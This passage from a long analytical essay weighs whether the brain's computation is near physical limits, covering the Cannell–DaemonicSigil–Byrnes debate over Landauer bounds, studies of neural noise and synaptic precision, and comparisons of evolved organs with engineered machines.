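Cannell also argues that heat prevents a much smaller brain. If the brain's radius shrank by a factor of ten while its power stayed the same, and it could lose heat only by radiation, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to glow red. But blood cools the brain, and a commenter objected that a smaller brain would also have shorter wires and use less power. Under the commenter's formula, these effects cancel out and the temperature stays the same. Cannell doubted this because a given flow of coolant can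 carry away only a limited amount of heat. The radiation figure is a poor guide for any brain or chip with working cooling, and neither calculation establishes how small a brain could be.

### Six orders of magnitude or one

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) says that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to 100% efficient, while the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He attributes this inefficiency to the thousands of ions that neurons have to pump in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite (a branch that receives signals).

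His post doesn't derive the figure, but a simple calculation gives a similar one. At 1e15 synaptic operations per second, 20 watts allows about 125,000 eV per operation. If an operation needed to erase only 10 bits, the Landauer limit would be 0.2 eV, about 600,000 times less. At 1e14 operations per second, the ratio would be about 6 million.

Cannell reaches a very different answer in *Brain Efficiency* by asking what a practical device would need, starting with reliability. Heat jostles the particles that store a bit, and can flip the bit if its energy barrier is low. With a barrier of 0.02 eV, the bit is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it is wrong about 1% of the time, and at 1 eV the standard formula gives about one error in 1e17. He estimates that a GPU would still make about two errors a month at 1 eV, because it switches so many transistors so often. He therefore uses about 1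 eV (50 times the Landauer limit) for reliable bits, and 0.1 eV where some noise is acceptable.

Cannell then treats a synaptic operation as an analog multiplication, in which the synapse scales an incoming signal by its weight. The number of charged particles that cross a membrane represents the result, and that number varies randomly by roughly its square root. Distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) therefore takes around 256² particles, or 65,000. His own formula gives about 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, each multiplication then uses 10,000 eV, and a brain that does 1e14 to 1e15 of them per second needs 0.16 to 1.6 watts. He also points out that about the same number of ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical synaptic event, which suggests that synapses evolved to use few more ions than they need.

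The last part of his estimate covers wires. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long (roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy). Each tile holds a bit and uses 0.1 to 1 eV to pass it to the next. This model predicts the energy use of wires in real chips well. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, carrying an average of 10 bits per second, so the wiring needs up to about 1 watt.

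The synapses and wires together need a minimum of 1 to 3 watts for reliable signalling, which is within about one order of magnitude of the 20 watts the brain actually uses. At 1e14 synaptic operations per second, most of that minimum comes from the wires. Cannell's figure for the synapses alone is less than a hundredth of the brain's 20 watts.

The choice of 8 bits also matters a great deal. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Since each extra bit of precision multiplies the number of particles by four, a 5-bit multiplication would take 1/64 as much energy as an 8-bit one. He answers that synapses vary, and that the most precise ones account for most of the average energy use. He also cites research suggesting that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well. That is a reasonable basis for an estimate,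 but it assumes that a good learner has to resemble an artificial neural network, which is one of the points in dispute.

### The physics behind the replies

In April 2023, Cannell wrote in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that Yudkowsky did not understand the Landauer limit and had ignored the energy needed for analog multiplication and wiring. Within days, DaemonicSigil disputed each step of Cannell's estimate in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

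DaemonicSigil first objected that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but erasing the bit need not waste all the energy in that barrier. A device can lower the barrier, gradually raise the energy of the "1" state so that the particle settles into the "0" state, and then restore the barrier. If it does this slowly and recovers the energy it used to move the barrier, the average heat released approaches kT ln 2 while the chance of an error stays tiny. Slow erasure makes the computer wait, and the machinery that controls it also uses energy, but these are engineering limitations that don't follow from Landauer's principle.

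The multiplication could also be digital. A digital multiplier takes two 8-bit numbers, so discarding both inputs erases at most 16 bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, that is no more than 0.32 eV, about 30,000 times less than Cannell's minimum. A conventional multiplier also erases many intermediate results, so getting close to 0.32 eV would require reversible circuits.

| Basis for the estimate | Energy per multiplication | Power for 1e15 per second |
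|---|---|---|
| DaemonicSigil's digital minimum | 0.32 eV | 0.00005 watts |
| Cannell's analog minimum, without wiring | 10,000 eV | 1.6 watts |
| The brain's whole budget, shared between synaptic operations | 125,000 eV | 20 watts |

The brain's energy budget is about 12 times Cannell's minimum for synapses and about 400,000 times DaemonicSigil's. Both sides can therefore accept the same facts about neurons and still disagree about the minimum by a factor of more than 10,000.

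The disagreement is even larger for wires, because thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had mentioned light and superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) as ways to send signals without the energy loss of ordinary wires, but dismissed both as impractical inside chips. DaemonicSigil thought Cannell had no good reason to rule out superconductors, since some already work when cooled with liquid nitrogen.

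In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023), who has a physics PhD, rejects the idea that an ordinary metal wire is a row of separate bits. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. Neighbouring segments never hold different values, so passing the signal along does not merge different states into one, and Landauer's reason for a minimum energy loss does not apply.

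Byrnes thinks it was a coincidence that Cannell's tiles predicted the energy use of real chips so well. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and engineers use the same voltage for the wires because that is simplest. A standard formula for the energy needed to charge a wire to that voltage gives a result close to Cannell's. But a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal that stands out clearly from the noise. Since the energy rises with the square of the voltage, wires use around a million times more energy than they need to.

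Engineers could close that gap with microscopic devices that raise the voltage just before each transistor, or with switches that work at much lower voltages. Byrnes lists several candidates, some of which have worked in laboratories, but he does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

One commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tile model to papers by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov. According to the commenter, the papers estimate the energy needed to copy a switch's output to about four others in a chip packed as densely as possible. For long wires, the papers use ordinary electrical formulas, so the commenter concluded that Cannell had applied an approximation for tiny distances as a general law.

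Another commenter, spxtr, tested that law on a coaxial cable 100 metres long. With a one-watt input signal at 5 gigahertz, the cable turns more than 90% of the power into heat, but its theoretical capacity is still about 160 billion bits per second. That works out to about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below the 10 femtojoules that Cannell's model gives as the minimum for his less reliable bits. Multiplying the assumed noise by 10 or even 100 raises the energy only to about 0.07 femtojoules.

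Cannell acknowledged that he should not have called his wire figure "fundamental". He now describes it as a trade-off, in which thick cables can carry bits with little energy but take up far too much room to connect billions of tiny components. He also argued that axons and chip wires use similar amounts of energy for their size, even though evolution and engineers arrived at them separately, and that this is evidence of a real limit on such devices. His figure for axons with an insulating sheath is about 5e-21 joules per bit per nanometre, which he said was similar to the figures for copper wires in chips and coaxial cable. But spxtr's cable uses nearly a hundred times less energy per bit per nanometre, so the agreement is looser than he suggests.

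The trade-off is much more plausible than the tile model, but we can't judge how well axons perform directly from the argument about metal wires. An axon is a poor conductor and has to regenerate the impulse along its length, so sending a signal further takes more energy. Axons use this energy to pump ions because they are parts of living cells, and wires made of other materials would not necessarily need as much.

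### Cannell's answer and the contest

Cannell's main defence was that he had been talking about conventional, irreversible computers, which include the brain and every chip in general use. He agreed that a reversible machine could eventually beat the brain on energy, but he doubted that anyone would build one soon. He thought Yudkowsky's passage was also about conventional computation, since Yudkowsky had blamed the pumping of ions. When a commenter objected that "thermodynamic limits" sounds much stronger than "limits for conventional computation", Cannell accepted that he should add the qualifier.

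That qualifier makes the claim much weaker, because future inventions might remove a limit that depends on today's materials, switches and manufacturing methods, while they will almost certainly not overturn the second law of thermodynamics. DaemonicSigil and Byrnes have the better argument about what physics allows. Cannell's estimate is more useful for guessing how much the next few generations of chips might improve, because nobody has a practical plan for getting near the thermodynamic limit.

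The exchange led Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to hold a contest, offering $250 for careful checks of the technical claims in Cannell's analysis. He had been impressed enough by the analysis to give a talk about it. The contest drew more than a hundred technical comments. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested testing the wire limit on a real cable. Cannell helped pay for the prizes.

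Gietelink Oldenziel described himself as a layman and judged entries by how much they added to the debate, so the awards do not show who was right. But the exchange made him "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view, and he came to think the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brains and computers sensible.

### Energy per operation and the number of operations

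Even settling the physics dispute would not show how good the brain's learning algorithm is. The energy needed to learn something is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations. The Landauer limit concerns the energy per operation, while the learning algorithm determines how many operations are needed. In the noiseless parity problem, for example, algebra needs vastly fewer operations than trying every subset, though both methods could run on the same chip with the same energy per operation.

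Max, a commenter on the contest results, made the related point that FLOP/s measures a computer's output, while synaptic operations per second measure activity inside the brain and don't imply any particular level of performance. If we measured people by the multiplications they complete, someone who took a couple of minutes to multiply two decimal numbers would manage less than 0.01 FLOP/s.

The energy evidence could still matter indirectly, as a sign of how thoroughly evolution optimises. Yudkowsky argues that if evolution left neurons so inefficient after hundreds of millions of years, it is unlikely to have perfected the much younger abilities behind human intelligence. Cannell argues instead that efficient neurons suggest efficient learning, since evolution produced both. Neither inference is strong, because natural selection favoured saving energy far more strongly than it favoured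 a talent for physics or software.

A machine also doesn't have to run on 20 watts, as the brain does. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the absurd idea that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. A powerful desktop computer uses about 1,000 watts, and a single rack in a data centre uses about 10,000. If a human-level system needed 20,000 watts, a thousand times as much as a brain, its electricity would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell has conceded that energy is not a tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he expects it to become a larger share of the cost later. A one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as 50 million human brains use, and its owners could use all of it to run a single machine.

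## Measurements of noise, redundancy and overhead in neurons

Some of the brain's synaptic operations may be needed only to make up for unreliable or slow parts. A machine with better parts could skip them and do the same work with fewer FLOP, even with the brain's own learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have measured the noise in neurons in some detail, but working out how many operations are needed only because of that noise is much harder, because activity that looks redundant often has another use.

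### Where the noise comes from

The channels that let ions through a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random. The squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre wide, has so many channels that the randomness averages out. But the axons that make most local connections in the cortex are only about 0.3 micrometres wide. In axons thinner than that, a single sodium channel that opens by chance can set off a false impulse. Simulations suggest that false impulses would make axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres useless, and the thinnest axons found in any species are about that size. Noise therefore limits how tightly the brain's wiring can be packed.

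Channel noise also makes impulses arrive slightly early or late. Zimmer (2008), a science journalist, reports that a series of impulses can lose more than 25% of its information as it travels along a neuron.

Synapses add more noise. An arriving impulse may release a packet of about 2,000 transmitter molecules or nothing, and at many small synapses in the brain the chance of release is low. Even when a synapse releases a packet, the effect often varies by 20% or more from one occasion to the next, because packets differ in size and the molecules drift across the gap at random.

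No later processing can recover information that the senses have lost, so animals devote a lot of energy and weight to sensing a clean signal. A fly's light-sensitive cells use about 10% of the energy it uses at rest, and the optics of its eyes make up more than 20% of the load it carries in flight.

Some of what looks like noise carries information. Predictable signals waste capacity, so an efficient code looks random to anyone who cannot decode it. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* adds that experimenters cannot control everything a neuron responds to. For example, neurons in the visual cortex can take part in mental imagery, so an experimenter who ignores what a volunteer is imagining will see a lot of unexplained variation.

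### How one extra impulse spreads

London, Roth and colleagues avoided this problem in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010) by measuring how a single extra impulse affects the rest of the network. In anaesthetised rats, they injected small pulses of current into 40 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. From the responses, they estimated that one ordinary input makes the receiving neuron fire an extra impulse about 1.9% of the time. Each neuron connects to about 1,500 others, so one extra impulse causes about 28 more (give or take 13). If every extra impulse had the same effect, the fifth round would produce about 17 million.

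The disturbance stops growing because it also reaches neurons that inhibit others, and extra and missing impulses start to cancel out. By then, the pattern of activity across the network has changed. The team checked the estimate by triggering single impulses in one neuron and recording its neighbours. The neighbours' firing rates rose by 0.03 to 0.065 impulses per second, close to the predicted 0.04 to 0.08.

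London and colleagues calculated that this process makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, while a typical input changes it by only about 1 millivolt. A neuron can fire at a precise moment only if its voltage rises fast enough to stand out from these fluctuations. In their recordings, rises fast enough to time an impulse to within a millisecond occurred about once every three hours in each neuron. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the average firing rate of a large group of neurons carries the information. They acknowledged that anaesthesia may have made fast rises rarer, and that rapidly changing stimuli can make neurons in the same part of the cortex fire with millisecond precision.

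A rate code uses many impulses to send what a single well-timed impulse could, which suggests that a machine could use far fewer, but noise-free parts alone would not make this possible. The connections between neurons amplify small differences whatever the neurons are made of, so even a perfect digital copy of the network would respond to one extra input impulse with a different pattern of activity. The copy would still need a code that tolerates such differences, unless its designers also changed the network.

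### What averaging costs

Suppose each neuron in a group encodes the strength of a signal with a typical error of 10%, and the errors are independent. Averaging the outputs of N neurons divides the error by the square root of N, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Averaging a hundred neurons therefore reduces the error to 1%, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many neurons and roughly a hundred times as much energy.

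Nearby neurons share many of their inputs, so their errors are often correlated. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, averaging N neurons gives an error of √((1 − r)/N + r) times the single-neuron error. As N grows, this factor falls toward √r rather than zero. The table shows the result for an illustrative correlation of 0.1.

| Neurons averaged | Error if independent | Error if r = 0.1 |
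|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.2% |

With this correlation, averaging any number of neurons can't do better than averaging ten independent ones, so the last 900 neurons in the table barely reduce the noise further. This limit applies only to plain averaging. If half the neurons fire more as the signal gets stronger and the other half fire less, subtracting the total of one half from the total of the other removes noise that affects both equally. Brains may use arrangements like this, so correlated noise does not necessarily make most neurons in a large group useless.

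A digital chip needs much less extra hardware than neurons do to increase precision. Making a number ten times as precise takes only three or four more bits, so if a hundred neurons carried one number with an error of 1%, a seven-bit number could replace them.

That would be a very large saving, but it is unclear how often the brain has a hundred neurons doing so little. The same neurons can carry information about several things at once, and variation that is noise for one purpose may be a signal for another. Most tasks may not need 1% precision either. When people misjudge a complicated situation, their brains may be relying on too simple a model of it. A better learning algorithm might fix that, but less noisy neurons would not.

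### How precise are synapses?

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found that synapses' weights are more precise than their unreliable signalling might suggest. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus about six micrometres across, which contained 449 synapses. In a few places, the same axon had connected twice to the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair had been exposed to the same activity on both sides, so a precise learning process should have given them the same strength.

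Bartol and colleagues could not measure strength directly, so they measured the size of the spine, the small bump on the dendrite where the synapse sits. Earlier work had linked spine size closely to strength. In 17 pairs from three rats, the paired spines were close in size, with a typical variation of about 8%. Given that variation, the 60-fold range of sizes in the sample has room for about 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time, or 4.7 bits per synapse. Small spines matched as closely as large ones. The sample is small and comes from one region of the rat brain, but errors in measuring the spines would tend to make pairs look less alike, so the true figure could be higher.

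A synapse that often fails can reach this precision only by averaging over many impulses. If it releases transmitter on 10% of impulses, averaging out the failures to within 8% takes about 1,300 impulses, or 22 minutes at one impulse per second. At a release rate of 50%, it takes about 145 impulses, or a little over two minutes. Other kinds of noise would make both times longer. Averaging for this long is plausible because chemical processes inside the spine add up signals over minutes to hours.

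The calculation shows a real disadvantage of unreliable parts, since a computer can read or change a stored weight exactly in one step. But it doesn't show that the brain needs 1,300 impulses to use a synapse, because whether a neuron fires depends only on its total input. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 impulses of equal strength at about the same time, each with a 10% chance of releasing transmitter. About 100 will release it, with a typical variation of 9.5, so the total is accurate to within about 10% straight away.

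At 4.7 bits each, 1e14 synapses could hold about 60 terabytes. An adult's useful knowledge may take up far less, partly because the cortex cannot share weights between parts that do the same job. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suggests that a learner uses most of its spare capacity to track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. He thinks this would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one. If he is right, much of the brain's apparent redundancy is useful during learning, and removing it would save computation only after learning.

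### Slow signals and the cerebellum

Nerve impulses travel at no more than about 100 metres per second, and much more slowly in thin axons. The brain takes about a tenth of a second to see a ball and respond, and in that time a ball thrown at 10 metres per second moves about a metre. Catching it therefore requires the brain to predict where both the ball and the hand will be.

Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps coordinate movement, is a "massive workaround" for this slowness. If so, a machine with fast wiring might manage without it. By his figures, the cerebellum holds half the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses. The usual estimates of the brain's computation count synapses, so removing the cerebellum would cut the total by less than half.

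Many specialists give the cerebellum a broader role. In the 1990s, the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann described patients whose cerebellar damage had impaired their planning, language and control of emotion as well as their movement. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because slow signals could delay thinking too. A more serious difficulty is that prediction would be useful even if signals travelled instantly, because limbs take time to speed up and slow down, and the senses are noisy. Engineers program robots to combine predictions of an arm's position with sensor readings because the combination is more accurate than either alone. A machine with fast wiring would still have to do some of this computation, so even the factor of two is probably too high.

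### When noise saves energy or helps with the task

Failed releases save energy. If all 1,000 impulses in the example triggered a release, there would be ten times as many releases, and the receiving neuron would have to pump out roughly ten times as many ions. Its total would be more exact, but it may not need that precision. Signals' effects on receiving neurons account for about a third of the energy the brain spends on signalling, so keeping releases rare has a clear evolutionary benefit. Bartol and colleagues also suggest that synaptic failures may be a way to save energy, since memory requires a stable weight but doesn't require every impulse to read it accurately.

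Using many slow neurons can also take less space and energy than using a few fast ones. According to *Why a Bigger Brain*, a chapter on the design of nervous systems, an axon's width grows in proportion to its firing rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the axon's volume and the energy it needs. An impulse also carries less information, on average, when a neuron fires often. Ten axons that each fire once a second take up about a tenth of the space of one axon that fires ten times a second, even though using ten neurons instead of one may look wasteful.

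Noise can even improve performance. A signal too weak to bring a neuron to its firing threshold normally has no effect. Moderate noise sometimes pushes the voltage over the threshold, more often when the signal is stronger, so some of the information gets through. Experiments have shown this effect in human balance and in the hunting of paddlefish, which sense electric fields. McDonnell (2011) proposes the name "stochastic facilitation" for all such benefits but acknowledges that theory and experiment do not yet fully agree about them.

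Random failures might also help with learning. Some statistical methods sample possible explanations at random, in proportion to how probable each one is, and Bartol and colleagues suggest that unreliable synapses could produce such samples. They also compare synaptic failure to dropout, a technique in which engineers switch off random parts of an artificial network during training so that it does not merely memorise its examples. These uses are plausible, but nobody has shown that the brain's noise is at the best level for them. A computer can generate random numbers only when they help, so the benefits of noise are a weak argument that noisy parts are as good as reliable ones.

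### How much does a single neuron compute?

Neurons may instead do far more than the usual estimates assume. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron. Imitating it took a network with five to eight layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021). *In the Spotlight*, a note from ELSC, the brain research centre at the researchers' university, puts the number of simple artificial neurons needed at 600 to 900.

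Most of that complexity came from NMDA channels, which open only when transmitter is present and the membrane's voltage is already raised. The preprint of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* reports that a single hidden layer was enough until the simulation included these channels. They let neighbouring synapses strengthen each other's effects, which a neuron could use to detect combinations of inputs that would otherwise take several neurons to detect. If the brain makes good use of this ability, counting one FLOP per synaptic operation underestimates the brain's computation, and there is less waste to remove.

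But the size of a network that imitates a neuron depends on what it has to copy and what it is made of. Beniaguev's networks had to predict the timing of impulses to the millisecond. If London and colleagues are right about the rate code, the rest of the cortex makes little use of such exact timing, so much of the networks' computation may have gone into details that don't matter. In the preprint, the network also ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation of the same neuron, so the amount of computation in that simulation is not a measure of what the neuron computes.

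Byrnes makes the same point with the example of a laptop that simulates a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, which takes far more steps than multiplying directly. He also cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play the games, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC.

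The analogy is imperfect because engineers design chips so that only the ones and zeros matter, while neurons evolved without that constraint. Someone who knows a chip's design can safely ignore everything else about its transistors, but a detail of a neuron that looks like an accident of biology may be useful. The calculator example shows that a system can be hard to simulate even when its computation is simple, but it doesn't show how simple a neuron's computation is. Byrnes cuts his estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of about 100 to allow for the possibility that it is simpler than a simulation suggests, and says he has no justification for the number.

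### How large a saving?

The measurements most directly support a saving from failed releases. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic operations per second counts every impulse that reaches a synapse, including those that release no neurotransmitter. If only 10% to 50% of impulses have any effect, the brain performs two to ten times fewer effective operations than his range implies. A program could in principle skip the rest, if choosing which to skip took very little computation.

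This saving can't be multiplied by a further saving from smaller groups of neurons, because larger groups are partly there to average out the noise from failed releases. A machine that copied the failures would still need the large groups, while one with reliable synapses could use smaller groups but would have to process every impulse. Adding the cerebellum changes the result by less than a factor of two. A total saving of up to about tenfold is therefore reasonable. A saving of 100-fold or more would require many groups of neurons to carry only one number each, or most of the detail inside neurons to be irrelevant. Either could be true, but nobody has measured how common such groups are or how much of the detail the brain uses.

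## Evolved designs compared with physical limits and engineered machines

Evolution also produced eyes, kidneys and wings, whose performance is much easier to measure than how well the brain learns. If these organs usually come close to the best possible design, that is some reason to think the brain's learning algorithm does too. If engineers often beat them by large factors, there may be a lot of room to improve on the brain's algorithm as well.

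Engineers' successes are more informative than their failures, however. If a machine outperforms an organ, the organ had at least that much room for improvement. If the machine does worse, the organ's design may be close to perfect, or the engineers may just be behind. Only a comparison with a physical limit can show that little room remains.

### Designs near a physical limit

Light comes in indivisible units called photons. In the early 1940s, Selig Hecht and two colleagues found that people in the dark could see flashes when their retinas absorbed only about 5 to 14 photons. Those photons were spread over about 500 rods, the cells that detect dim light, so two would rarely have struck the same one. A single photon must therefore be enough to trigger a rod, and later recordings from individual rods confirmed this. Rods also rarely respond when there is no light. A monkey's rod holds about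 100 million molecules of light-sensitive pigment, yet heat triggers one only about once every 160 seconds.

No detector can do better than respond to a single photon, but the eye as a whole loses most of the light that reaches it. Hecht's flashes contained 54 to 148 photons when they reached the front of the eye, and about nine in ten of those photons had no effect. The best silicon sensors register more than 90% of the photons that reach them.

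The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming and sensing whether the concentration of nutrients is rising. Molecules reach it at random, so any count of them has some error. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated that the smallest possible relative error is about 1/√(TcaD), where T is the time spent counting, c the concentration, a the cell's radius and D a measure of how fast the molecules diffuse. If a cell with a radius of 1 micrometre counts for one second at a concentration of 600 molecules per cubic micrometre, and D is a typical 1,000 square micrometres per second, the error is at least about 0.13%.

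Berg and Purcell concluded that *E. coli* comes close to the best possible design. This textbook example now looks weaker, because Henry Mattingly and colleagues reported in 2024 that the bacterium's signalling captures roughly a hundred times less information than the arriving molecules carry. They attributed the loss to noise inside the cell.

ATP synthase, whose efficiency Yudkowsky praised, has a better claim to near-perfect efficiency. It is a rotary motor a few nanometres wide that makes three ATP molecules per turn, and it can also run in reverse, using ATP to turn. In the late 1990s, Japanese researchers attached a visible filament to the motor's shaft and watched it rotate in steps of a third of a turn. Each step did about 8e-20 joules of work against the surrounding fluid, nearly all the energy that one ATP molecule supplies.

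### Where engineers win

Commercial solar panels turn more than 20% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Crops typically store about 1% over a year, and their theoretical maximum is around 5%. Plants store energy as fuel, so a fairer comparison would include turning the panel's electricity into gas. That step is about 40% efficient, which still leaves about 8% of the sunlight's energy.

Nerve impulses travel at up to about 100 metres per second, while signals in wires travel at roughly half the speed of light, according to *Brain Efficiency*. The signals in wires are therefore more than a million times as fast. Animals cannot grow copper wires, but that explains only part of the difference. The squid's giant axon has to be up to a millimetre wide to carry impulses at about 25 metres per second. Mammals wrap their axons in fatty insulation, which lets an axon more than a hundred times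 thinner match that speed. The squid's ancestors never evolved this insulation, even though it requires only living tissue.

Vehicles can move much faster than animals and carry much more. A cheetah reaches about 100 kilometres per hour, while a jet-powered car passed 1,200 in 1997. The largest mining trucks carry more than 400 tonnes, about the weight of 70 elephants. Vehicles often need far more energy for such speeds and loads, but some designs are more energy-efficient than animals. A cyclist uses about a fifth of the energy per kilometre that a walker does, with the same muscles. Bicycles need smooth ground, which most animals never had, and no animal has evolved wheels.

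### Flight depends on the measure

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compared two flying animals with ten aircraft. It estimated how far each flies per unit of energy, and also multiplied that distance by the flyer's mass to give heavy flyers credit for moving more. The table gives the middle estimates for some of the flyers.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
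|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 112 | 1,490 |

The butterfly flies about 170 million times as far as the 747 on the same energy, but the 747 moves each kilogram about three times as far per joule. The first measure would matter to a designer who wanted to deliver a message, and the second to an airline.

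Without the Zephyr, evolution wins on both measures. *flights of wonder*, a post announcing the original comparison, summarized the result as "Evolution mostly won". After AI Impacts added the Zephyr in 2022, engineers led on mass times distance by a factor of about 50.

That lead comes from the way AI Impacts calculated the figure. The Zephyr is an unmanned solar plane that recharges its batteries in daylight to fly through the night (Airbus, *The world's most advanced solar-powered High Altitude Platform Station*). AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divided the 56,000 kilometres of a record flight by the energy in a single battery charge, so staying up twice as long would have doubled the plane's calculated efficiency.

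AI Impacts also gives the length of the flight as 26 days, but according to the announcement it quotes, that was the previous record, and the new flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the batteries emptied every night, the plane used about 62 charges, and its score falls to about 1.8, slightly below the albatross's 2.2. The score would be higher if the batteries only partly emptied, and lower if it included the sunlight that powered the motors during the day. The albatross's score similarly omits the energy the bird takes from the wind.

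AI Impacts treats the comparison as weak evidence, partly because none of these flyers was designed only for efficiency. An albatross also has to find food and raise chicks, and the Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person.

### Christiano's comparison

In her 2020 draft report, Cotra estimated how much computation a human-level AI would use compared with a brain. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022), one of her inputs was a comparison of evolved and human-made designs that Christiano had put together from rough calculations.

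| Machine | Measure | Compared with the evolved version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay its energy cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay its energy cost | 100 times worse |
| V100, a 2017 GPU | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
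| V100 | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Moving machines | Energy use | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times more energy or mass than evolved designs for the same performance, and that the gap was more consistent than he expected. If the same gap applied to intelligence, one could estimate an early human-level AI's needs from the brain's.

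Several of the entries depend on questionable estimates. Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over a week and guessed, from the kidneys' share of body mass, that they use half a watt. But kidneys use far more energy than most tissue of the same weight, and standard physiological figures suggest around 6 watts for the pair, which reduces the gap from about 340-fold to under 30-fold. For solar panels, he converted their price into energy and found that they take about 4,000 days to generate that much, compared with half a day for the fastest-growing water plants. Direct estimates of the energy used to make a panel put the time at about a year, which makes the gap roughly ten times smaller.

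The comparison between eyes and cameras depends heavily on the measure used. Multiplying the eye's published advantages in resolution, speed and sensitivity makes it about a million times better than most cameras for the power it uses, and 10,000 to 100,000 times better than the most balanced camera, a sensor from 2003. Christiano divided the gap for that sensor by ten because the eye does not achieve all its best figures at once. For example, its vision is sharpest only in a small area in the centre.

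The GPU entry is based on an estimate that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, a disputed figure. At that rate, the brain does about 300 times as many FLOP per joule as a V100, before Christiano's adjustments for precision and communication. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the ratio would be only about three. Both ratios compare hardware, not learning algorithms.

The gaps also change with time. The V100 does several thousand times as many FLOP per joule as the ordinary desktop processor from 2000 that Christiano used for comparison. Measured by mass times distance, the Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross, while the 747 is less than four times worse. A handful of rough estimates can't establish a typical gap for any given date, though one may exist, and nobody has a good theory of why such different technologies should all lag evolution by the same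 amount.

Cotra also compared AI systems with animals that had similar computing power. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program seemed about as impressive as a honeybee, though Alexander says he has no idea what that means. She settled on a tenfold penalty, so a human-level AI would need about 1e16 FLOP/s to run. She described the report's estimates as "very much in flux" when she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines*. The penalty was a guess about the machines people would build first, so it implies little about how efficient machines could eventually become.

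### How the choice of cases affects the result

Choosing different cases could easily reverse the result. Christiano's list omits how much cargo a bird can carry compared with an airliner, and how many digits a person can multiply in ten seconds compared with a calculator. Machines would win both comparisons by huge factors.

His focus on artificial organs also excludes some of evolution's best designs. An implant that used 100 times as much energy as the real organ would often be useless to a patient, so nobody builds one and the organ is left out of the comparison. AI Impacts listed more than thirty problems, from hovering to toxicity, on which it might compare evolved and engineered solutions. The problems concern bodies, structures and senses, and none tests reasoning or learning.

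Despite these problems, there is some pattern. Evolution does best on old, simple functions where natural selection strongly favoured saving energy or detecting a weak signal, as in ATP synthase and the eye's rod cells. It does worst where a better solution needs materials that living things cannot make, or a design that small changes are unlikely to reach.

Photosynthesis is an exception, even though it is more than two billion years old and plants depend on it for their energy. Selection probably favoured leaves that need few resources to grow and can repair themselves, and leaves do beat solar panels on both counts. But if we choose the measure after seeing the result, we can make almost any organ look nearly optimal.

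### Early vision and abstract science

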